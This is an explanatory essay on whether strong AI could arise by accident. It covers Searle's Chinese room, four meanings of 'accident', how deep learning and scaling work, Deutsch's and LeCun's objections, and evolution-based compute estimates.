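# Whether strong AI could arise by accident, and what past surprises in AI show

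## What "by accident" could mean

Strong artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several companies openly aim to build it. People have long disagreed about whether such a machine could be created by accident, without anyone planning it or knowing how to make it. Both sides cite earlier milestones in AI, most often AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that beat a professional at the board game Go in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Many people had expected such wins to take years longer.

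Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "Strong AI" has two largely unrelated senses, and "by accident" has at least four.

### A real mind, or general ability

The philosopher John Searle introduced the label "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for a view he wanted to refute. The view is that a computer with the right program is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He contrasted this with weak AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind.

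His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, though the story never says so. Schank's program could give answers of that kind, and some people concluded that it understood the story.

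Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some symbols with others. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and by following the rules he passes back symbols that are answers. Even if his answers were indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he would still understand no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks. One common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

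Philosophers still argue about this, but their dispute has almost no bearing on whether strong AI could arise by accident. Searle assumes from the outset that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a machine could equal people at every intellectual task and still have no mind. His argument doesn't show whether anyone can build that machine, or how much its builders would need to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also notes that the argument does not challenge the weaker claim that computers can simulate mental abilities. So a reader can accept Searle's argument and still expect strong AI, in the sense of general ability, to arrive without warning. The term has that sense from here on.

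AGI is not sharply defined either. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving about, and that human thinking is not really general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a machine must score 100% to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term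 memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Newer models have come out since. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90% and fall short of AGI under this definition, though many people who used it would readily call it AGI.

### Four kinds of accident

Something is *unintended* if nobody was trying to build it. Penicillin is the textbook case. In 1928 Alexander Fleming was studying bacteria when a stray mould got into one of his dishes and killed the bacteria around it. The AI equivalent would be a company that trains a model to plan delivery routes and finds that the model can do almost any office job. Several laboratories are now pursuing AGI, so strong AI can hardly be unintended for the field as a whole. But the team that first builds it could still be working on something else, or could be pursuing AGI without intending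 that particular system to reach it.

Something is *unplanned* if people were trying to build it, but nobody knew beforehand which step would work, or why. Charles Goodyear spent years in the 1830s looking for a way to stop rubber from going sticky in the heat and brittle in the cold. By the usual account, he found one when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. He could not have explained the chemistry behind it.

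AlphaGo is the usual example of an *unforeseen* machine, one that was built on purpose but arrived well before informed people expected it. The surprise of people who had never looked into computer Go is very weak evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the result.

Finally, strong AI could be *unrecognised*: it could exist before its builders knew, or agreed, that it did. One way this could happen is that the builders simply don't know what their system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models' performance at this jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. The report presents this as a capability that emerged suddenly, but it also fits the idea of an unrecognised ability rather well, because the change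 was in the prompt. The report adds that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the test examples that it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something.

Builders can also have all the test results and still disagree about what to call the machine. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave the same model 27%. The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, since a form of general intelligence may fall well short of an educated adult's, but no further experiment on GPT-4 would have settled the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes the 2025 systems' failure on the educated-adult test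 to the requirement of parity across the whole range of abilities. Someone who drops that requirement could reasonably date the arrival of AGI much earlier.

These meanings are easy to confuse, but they mostly vary independently. The one restriction is that an unintended machine cannot also be unplanned or unforeseen as defined above, because both definitions assume that someone was trying to build it. AlphaGo was intended but, to many people, unforeseen. The atomic bomb was intended and planned in great detail, yet some of the people best placed to judge did not foresee it. Werner Heisenberg, interned in England with other German nuclear physicists in August 1945, at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. A machine could also be unplanned but foreseen. A company that keeps enlarging its models might reach strong AI in the year a forecaster had predicted from a chart, with nobody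 able to explain which enlargement did it or why. Any of these machines could also go unrecognised for a while.

Evidence for one kind of accident is therefore often no evidence for another. AlphaGo's early arrival shows, at most, that forecasters got something wrong. DeepMind set out to build a strong Go program, so anyone who cites AlphaGo as evidence that strong AI could arise without anyone trying to build it needs a further argument.

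### Surprises and jumps

Whether an event is a surprise depends on what people expected, so the same event can surprise one person and not another.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The paper is by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happened at once. Because a discontinuity is measured against a trend, it is more objective than a surprise, but not entirely objective, since AI Impacts uses its own judgement to decide how the past trend should continue.

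Neither of these needs to involve an accident. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a huge jump in the trend of ship sizes. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to be that big, and people who had watched it being built beside the Thames can't have been surprised by its size. People can also be surprised when there is no jump. A measure can climb steadily for decades and still startle those who never plotted it when it passes the human level.

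AlphaGo is well known for surprising people, but whether it was a sudden jump in playing strength still needs checking. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a passage in which AI Impacts lists recent Go programs among possible discontinuities to investigate. AI Impacts planned to use the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which the gap between two players gives the expected share of wins, and wanted it adjusted for hardware. The adjustment is sensible because a program can get stronger through better ideas or by running on far more computers, and only the first would mean that the methods had suddenly improved.

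### How people make today's systems

Schank's program could handle the hamburger story because people had written down common knowledge about restaurants in a form it could use. If they had left out tipping, the program would have had no information about it. It is hard to see how such a program could acquire a broad ability that its programmers had never thought of.

Developers make current systems by a different method, deep learning. They choose an architecture, which is the general layout of a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. They also choose the data, which for a language model is an immense amount of text, and a training objective, which is a numerical score for how well the network is doing. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. An automatic procedure sets these weights,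 since nobody sets them by hand.

For a language model the basic objective is to predict the next word. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that really came next a probability p, its error, or loss, is

L = −ln p

so a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and certainty costs nothing. The procedure then works out, for each weight w, whether a slightly higher value would have made the loss larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

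new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η is a small step size the developers pick. The procedure then repeats this for the next piece of text. This first stage, pre-training, goes through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

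Developers don't write rules about restaurants, French grammar or long division when they train a model. If the finished model can handle questions about restaurants, that is because weights that help with them also lowered the loss. The developers know exactly what training procedure they ran, but they find out which skills it produced mostly by testing the model.

But pre-training is only the first stage. Developers then train the model on chosen material and reward it for outputs that people prefer or for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. They alternate this training with tests until the model does what they want. A developer who rewards correct proofs is aiming at mathematical skill, even if nobody tells the model how to find a proof. So developers deliberately trained some of a current model's skills, while the model learned others incidentally from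 the pre-training text.

The remaining ingredient is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute behind the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it grows 125-fold in three years. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more compute, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Bigger training runs account for most of the past decade's gains, but a growing share has recently come from the later training stages and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers.

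Scaling supports the idea of an accident in one way and weakens it in another. A company can make its next model ten times larger without any new ideas about what intelligence is, and according to the safety report, nobody can reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. But the computing for a leading training run costs around $500 million, and whoever approves that presumably expects something for the money. A company spending that much is unlikely to build a very capable machine without trying to, but it could quite easily build one without knowing why it works or how much it can do.

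### Where the views part

The oldest disagreement is over whether people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. A writer in Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* suggested that intelligence might emerge if people set up the right general conditions. He admitted that this sounds like throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle, but thought it might work anyway. Others think the comparison is enough to rule the idea out.

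People who agree on that question can still disagree about whether well-informed observers could have predicted AlphaGo, and whether it departed from the trend or only from their expectations. They may also disagree about whether forecasts usually predict AI advances too late, or whether people just remember the advances that came early. When a trained system does something nobody aimed for, they may dispute whether the ability is new or whether nobody had thought to test for it. They may also differ on whether a laboratory with a budget, a schedule and a testing team could reach strong AI without having planned the step that got it there, or without noticing that it had reached it.

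## The view that strong AI must be understood before it can be built

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has argued for years against the idea that intelligence might emerge under the right conditions. In "Creative blocks", a 2012 essay for *Aeon Magazine*, he compared hoping to build an AGI before understanding how one works to expecting skyscrapers "to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". Adding floors doesn't bring a skyscraper any closer to flying, because flight depends on principles the builders haven't used.

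### What Deutsch thinks is missing

Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. In a shorter version of the essay, on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he derives this from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate, to any desired accuracy, whatever the laws of physics require an object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, but people don't yet have that program.

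Deutsch thinks the distinguishing ability of strong AI is to create new explanations, and he takes his account of how people do this from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people form theories by guessing, and then criticise and test their guesses. He rejected the view that they get theories by induction, which means generalising from repeated experience. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) likewise treats scientific theories as bold conjectures that people can test against evidence but cannot derive from it.

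*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes his example of the calendar. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars, all with years beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when one began with 20, because he knew what the digits represented. A person who merely extended the pattern would have been surprised.

The same discussion quotes Deutsch's argument that programmers can't approach the problem in the usual way, by specifying what a program should output before they write it. A temperature converter, for example, is correct if its answers match a table. But nobody can list the acceptable outputs of a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, because whoever wrote the list would already need to have the explanation. Deutsch doesn't think that evolutionary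 algorithms solve this problem. They produce many variants of a program, keep the best and vary those again, so they need a way to judge the variants. Anything that could recognise general intelligence would itself need the ability that the programmers are trying to create.

He also gives a reason to doubt that small improvements will add up. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that biological evolution has to pass through organisms that survive, so limbs can become wings only if every change along the way leaves the animal viable. By contrast, an aircraft designer can propose a completely different tailplane in one sentence, and an engineer can reject it without building the aeroplanes in between, most of which wouldn't fly. His favourite example is deflecting asteroids, which strike so rarely that natural selection could never favour an animal for being slightly better at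 deflecting them.

Deutsch concluded in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that its difficulties were philosophical. But he also thought it plausible that a single idea stood between people and the breakthrough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His view therefore rules out a laboratory building strong AI without knowing why it works, but it allows for strong AI arriving unforeseen, since somebody could have the idea next year. Deutsch doesn't expect that. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which he called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent.

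### Dreyfus, Brooks and LeCun

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He remarked that by the standards AI researchers applied to their own work, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Each branch does bring the climber nearer the moon. Dreyfus thought that work on programs that played games, proved theorems and translated sentences kept following the same pattern, in which early success on easy cases led to confident predictions, and then progress stopped.

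Dreyfus's explanation was quite different from Deutsch's. He held that people's skill rests on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write most of this down as rules. This was a problem for programs made of rules, but it is less clearly a problem for networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus was more sympathetic to neural networks, although he doubted that they would generalise as people do without bodies and needs like ours. Someone who accepts his account of skill could reasonably conclude that AI researchers should not wait for a complete theory of intelligence.

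Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on the website Robohub, to calm fears of malevolent machines. He thought that people with such fears misjudged how far anyone was from building a machine with intentions of its own. With spectacular luck, he thought, the next thirty years might bring an AI with the intentions of a lizard. Deep learning could recognize a cat in a picture or predict that part of a jet engine was about to fail. But Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, "will not by itself" turn deep learning into human-level intelligence, Brooks wrote in a passage quoted in the blog post *Some AI items* (2014).

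Brooks argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it knows everything that a person who did the same thing would know. In a 2017 essay, he gave the example of someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. That person can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one, but the image-labelling programs of the time could not. Current models answer such questions easily, largely because of more training. Brooks's general warning is still reasonable, but his example now supports his opponents' view.

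Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a world model, an internal simulation that lets it predict the results of its actions and so plan, and that training on text won't provide a good enough one. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that is pursuing a different approach.

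One of his arguments is arithmetical. Suppose each word that a model writes has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n words then stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and an answer can never recover from a wrong word, then an answer of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 words has less than a 0.01% chance. The assumption that answers can't recover is weak, because models that reason at length before they answer often notice a mistake and go back.

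LeCun and Deutsch both reject scaling language models as a route to strong AI, but they disagree about what people must understand to build it. LeCun expects machines to learn their world models from video and other sensory data. Engineers would need to find the right architecture and training objective, but they would not need to understand everything the trained network had learned or have a philosophical theory of how people create explanations.

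### The argument, and its first premise

Without the comparisons, the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence is a specific, intricate function, and improving other kinds of program does not produce it.
2. Functions of that kind do not appear in a machine unless someone understands them.
3. Nobody understands this one.

If all of that is true, nobody can build strong AI at present, and nobody will create it accidentally by enlarging a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments…*, draws this conclusion from Deutsch's ideas. The post compares the belief that a mind will appear in a big enough network to the old belief that maggots arise from meat, and says that AGI "will not sneak up on us".

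Deutsch's main evidence that general intelligence is something specific comes from genetics. He thinks humans have it and apes don't, so the information for it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion found a gap in this argument. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the genetic difference contains only the fourth, but a programmer who starts from nothing must supply all four. The genetic difference therefore shows how little evolution had to add to an ape, which is almost no guide to how much people must add to a computer.

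Explanatory ability also may not be all or nothing. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast cited a survey that put 21–24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch generally attributes such differences to what people know and care about, not to a limit on what they could understand. That may be right, but it is very hard to test. If explanatory ability does come in degrees, a machine could acquire it gradually, and the comparison with a skyscraper, which doesn't fly even slightly, would be much weaker.

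Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and helped to popularise the term, replied to Deutsch within days. In "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet" (2012), he agreed that AGI was possible and that nobody had built it, but denied that bad philosophy was to blame. He argued that computers had been too weak, AGI research had received very little money, and nobody had yet fitted the parts together properly.

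Goertzel thinks that intelligence consists of high-level structures that emerge when many processes, such as memory, learning and perception, work closely together. Evolution adapted the parts of the brain to one another, much as it did the organs of the body. Parts that engineers design separately and then connect aren't adapted to one another in this way. He therefore accepts that general intelligence is intricate, but he thinks building it is an engineering problem, while Deutsch thinks it requires one idea that is still missing.

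Funding and computing power have since grown enormously, and AI systems have become far more capable, which favours Goertzel's view over the view that the only obstacle was philosophical. But the gains came mostly from enlarging one fairly uniform kind of network, and hardly at all from the careful integration of different algorithms that he recommended. Deutsch can also reply that none of these systems is an AGI, so nobody has yet shown that the philosophy was unnecessary.

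### Inventions that came before their explanation

The claim that intricate functions require understanding is the one that rules out an accident, and it is also the easiest to check against history. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that an engine which takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂ can turn into work at most the fraction

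1 − T₂/T₁

With steam at 373 kelvin (100°C) and a condenser at 313 kelvin (40°C), an engine can turn at most about 16% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%, and nobody at the time could have said how much they could be improved. Newcomen had no adequate theory of heat, but he knew why the piston moved. Experimenters had already shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, and his engine relied on both facts.

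The Wright brothers are closer to Deutsch's own comparison. They flew in 1903, before engineers had a usable theory of how a wing produces lift. They had measurements from testing some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and a good understanding of how a pilot could control the machine. They knew much more about flying than a builder of skyscrapers does, but far less than the phrase "in detail how it works" suggests.

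With medicines, the gap between use and understanding is often wider. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it acts until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about exactly how these drugs produce unconsciousness. A defender of Deutsch could reasonably reply that aspirin is a small molecule that interferes with a process in the body, where the intricate machinery already exists, while building a mind is closer to creating that machinery.

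Penicillin is the favourite example of a lucky discovery, but it supports both sides, because the discovery was an accident and turning it into a usable drug took years of deliberate work. In 1928 a stray mould killed the bacteria in Fleming's dish. He named the active substance penicillin and published a description of it, but it was unstable and he could not purify it. He used it mainly as a laboratory aid for isolating certain bacteria. About ten years later, a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next day the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The team's first patient with an infection, a policeman called Albert Alexander, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out, even though the doctors had been recovering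 the drug from his urine for reuse. American government laboratories and drug companies then had to work out how to produce it on a large scale.

So a chance observation produced a drug only after years of deliberate work, which counts against the idea that a finished strong AI could appear by accident. But the Oxford team did not understand how penicillin worked either. Biochemists established only in 1965 that it stops bacteria from completing their cell walls. The Oxford programme shows that a discovery may need deliberate development, but not that it must first be explained. The aim of making a drug also developed gradually. Florey later said that he and his colleagues had begun out of scientific interest and had hardly thought about helping the sick.

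Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, gives a way to sort these cases in *Serendipity: Towards a taxonomy and a theory* (2018). He classifies discoveries by whether the researchers had a particular target and what problem the discovery solves. In Walpolian serendipity, researchers look for one thing and find the solution to another problem. In Mertonian serendipity, they solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route. Researchers with no particular target may find something that solves an immediate problem, which Yaqub calls Bushian, or something that becomes useful only when a later problem comes up, which he calls Stephanian.

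Goodyear's rubber is Mertonian, since he had been looking for exactly that material. Fleming's discovery is Walpolian if his target was the variation among bacterial colonies that he was studying that summer. It looks more Mertonian if his target was a substance that kills bacteria, because he had been interested in such substances for years, and that interest surely helped him understand what he saw in the dish. Newcomen's engine does not belong in the typology, because he got what he was after without much luck and only lacked the theory.

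If a company aiming at AGI got there by training a larger model and could not say why that one worked, its luck would be like that of Charles Goodyear, who was looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat and found it by accident. Deutsch's argument has to rule out this kind of accident, and the history of invention gives little reason to do so. An AGI that nobody intended would need a different kind of luck. Its makers would have to find it while looking for something else, which is what Walpole meant by serendipity, or while looking for nothing in particular.

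It is not true in general that people must understand a thing before they can make it. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, because in all these cases the inventors understood part of the problem or could measure whether they were getting closer, and in the medical ones nature had supplied the intricate part. The weaker version would fail if an intricate function had appeared from scratch without anyone understanding it. Evolution is one candidate for such a case. Another is the trained network that translates between languages by rules nobody wrote and nobody can fully state. Deutsch can grant the second case and say that translation is not explanation, but he would then be defending a special claim about explanations and could no longer appeal to how invention works in general.

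### Whether nobody understands it

In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he described an AGI as the one kind of program that people do not understand "even in principle". Some of his critics on LessWrong deny this. They say that creativity is search, in which a program generates hypotheses, works out what each one implies and keeps those that fit the data. They also point to a mathematical theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that would have produced the observations so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight

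2^(−ℓ)

so that simpler hypotheses count for more. A predictor of this sort would have no trouble with Deutsch's calendar if it had seen how numbers behave elsewhere.

The difficulty is the size of the search. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of just 1,000 bits, far too many for any computer to try. Another commenter replied that calling creativity search is "correct, but not helpful", much like saying that dark matter is just physics. People would need to know how to find the few promising hypotheses quickly, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't explain how. Deutsch therefore has good reason to say that nobody has a full account of how people think of good explanations. That doesn't mean nobody understands enough to build a machine that can do it, and the Wrights' experience suggests that building one might require much less than a full account.

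When asked whether Popper had proved that AI can't be superintelligent, Deutsch told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. This applies to his own side too, since without such a theory nobody can prove that scaling will fail to produce AGI. Deutsch accepts that people have only arguments on such questions.

### What would refute it, and the recent results

The hosts of the Sana podcast asked Deutsch what a sign of progress would be. He said it would be a book or paper explaining what characterises an AGI and why a program with that property would be one, not something in a machine. On that answer alone, no system's performance could be evidence against his view.

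David Deutsch has since accepted a test that a machine could pass. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting on 24 September 2025 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked about a hypothetical "GPT-8". This model would solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The explanation matters to him because he thinks that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

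If a scaled-up language model passed Deutsch's test while nobody had a theory of how it did so, the claim that strong AI must be understood before it can be built would be false by his own standard. But no human has solved quantum gravity, so a machine as capable as an ordinary educated adult would fail the test. Anyone who waited for a machine to pass it before changing their mind could fail to recognize strong AI for years.

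Deutsch told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of AGI. In his view, much of what people do with their minds creates no knowledge. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless because the goal is fixed and the method known. A gardener, by contrast, keeps revising the idea of the garden while working. An ordinary program is better the more reliably it does what its makers specified, whereas an AGI would have to be free to reject the specification.

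This argument deals fairly well with the gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, since the organisers had set the problems and knew the answers. Open problems are harder for Deutsch to account for. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI tools had solved one of the problems left by Paul Erdős more or less autonomously. Nobody could have given the programmers a list of acceptable proofs, and the dark matter program had seemed impossible to specify because it lacked such a list. Deutsch's defenders can still say that Erdős chose the question, and that a computer can check a proof but can't check in the same way whether an explanation is good. Those differences are real, but they support a narrower claim than the claim that machines only recombine what people already know.

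Others who doubt that AGI has arrived put less weight on performance of any kind. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) responds to a commentary in Nature that declared language models to be AGI already. He objects that engineers designed these systems to produce the signs by which people recognise intelligence, so using those signs as the test is circular. This is a fair reason to distrust fluent conversation as evidence of intelligence, but a much weaker reason to distrust a new proof, because its correctness doesn't depend on what the system was designed to imitate.

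LeCun's position is easier to refute than Deutsch's. LeCun would be wrong if a model trained mainly on text became a strong AI that could plan even in unfamiliar situations. If his own company built strong AI first, using a world model that had learned from video and that nobody could fully explain, he would be right about language models, but Deutsch would be wrong that building strong AI requires a theory.

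## The view that search and scale can produce it without understanding

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing considered how people might get a computer to converse like an adult. He estimated that writing the whole program by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He preferred to write a much simpler program, comparable to the mind of a child, and then educate it.

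Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be much good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would cure it. He also said the teacher would often have very little idea what was going on inside the machine, even if he could predict some of its behaviour. Turing had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

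Turing's teacher intends to produce an intelligent machine, but he doesn't plan or understand the one he gets. Most people who think search or scale can replace understanding have this kind of accident in mind.

### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone intending or understanding it, which is a counterexample to the claim that an intricate function can't appear unless someone understands it. Animals that left more offspring became more common, and in some lineages intelligence helped them do so. This process had no judge able to recognise intelligence, although Deutsch objects that an evolutionary program would need one.

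The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both concluded from this that people could probably build human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In one, the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so clever engineers will probably solve it too. In the other, engineers run an evolutionary search on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did. Deutsch could accept the first version, since the engineers might succeed by working out how intelligence works, but the second doesn't require them to understand it.

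Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence for that. Suppose that intelligence appears on most planets with life, or alternatively on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it appeared. In terms of probability,

P(easy | we see that it evolved) / P(hard | we see that it evolved) = P(easy) / P(hard) × 1

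where the 1 is there because observers are certain to see this under either hypothesis. The observation leaves the odds where they were.

That calculation follows the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. If easy and hard evolution start out equally likely, adding this assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

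They therefore look for intelligence in other lineages, because the selection effect only guarantees that observers will find it in their own ancestry. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another about where they have hidden food. If it took extraordinary luck for clever animals to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems, it probably wouldn't have happened several times on one planet.

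The evidence has limits. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't grow into a general thinker. All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. No other living species has reached human level, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

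The timing of evolution provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete all of them within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is

(t / T)ⁿ

Intelligence took about 4.4 billion of the Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years to evolve. If it required seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets where it evolved would have produced it that early, compared with about one in five billion if it required a hundred. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, but a few remain possible, and the calculation can't show how hard those few were.

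This is moderate evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence once nervous systems existed. The selection effect weakens the argument that strong AI must be fairly easy to find, but it doesn't affect the more basic point that a process can produce intelligence without understanding it.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's total computation in 2020, in a long report that forecast when people could afford to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. At any moment about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive, and the average one was so small that its nervous system did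 about as much computing as a nematode worm's, 10⁴ FLOP per second. This gives

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A billion years is nearer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here.

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Evolution's total is larger by a factor of

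10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the gap would close in

ln(2 × 10¹⁴) / ln 5 ≈ 20 years

or around 2046, counting from Grok 4's release in 2025. Epoch AI's margin of error on the growth rate, from fourfold to sixfold, gives between 18 and 24 years.

This growth almost certainly can't continue for that long. If a leading run costs $500 million today, one that is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger would cost 10²³ dollars at today's prices, about a billion times the world's annual output. Even if the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the run would still cost millions of times the world's annual output after twenty years. The recent growth has depended on rising budgets and longer runs as well as cheaper chips. Longer runs alone account for about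 a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading laboratories have also been able to take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of them, Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry can build more.

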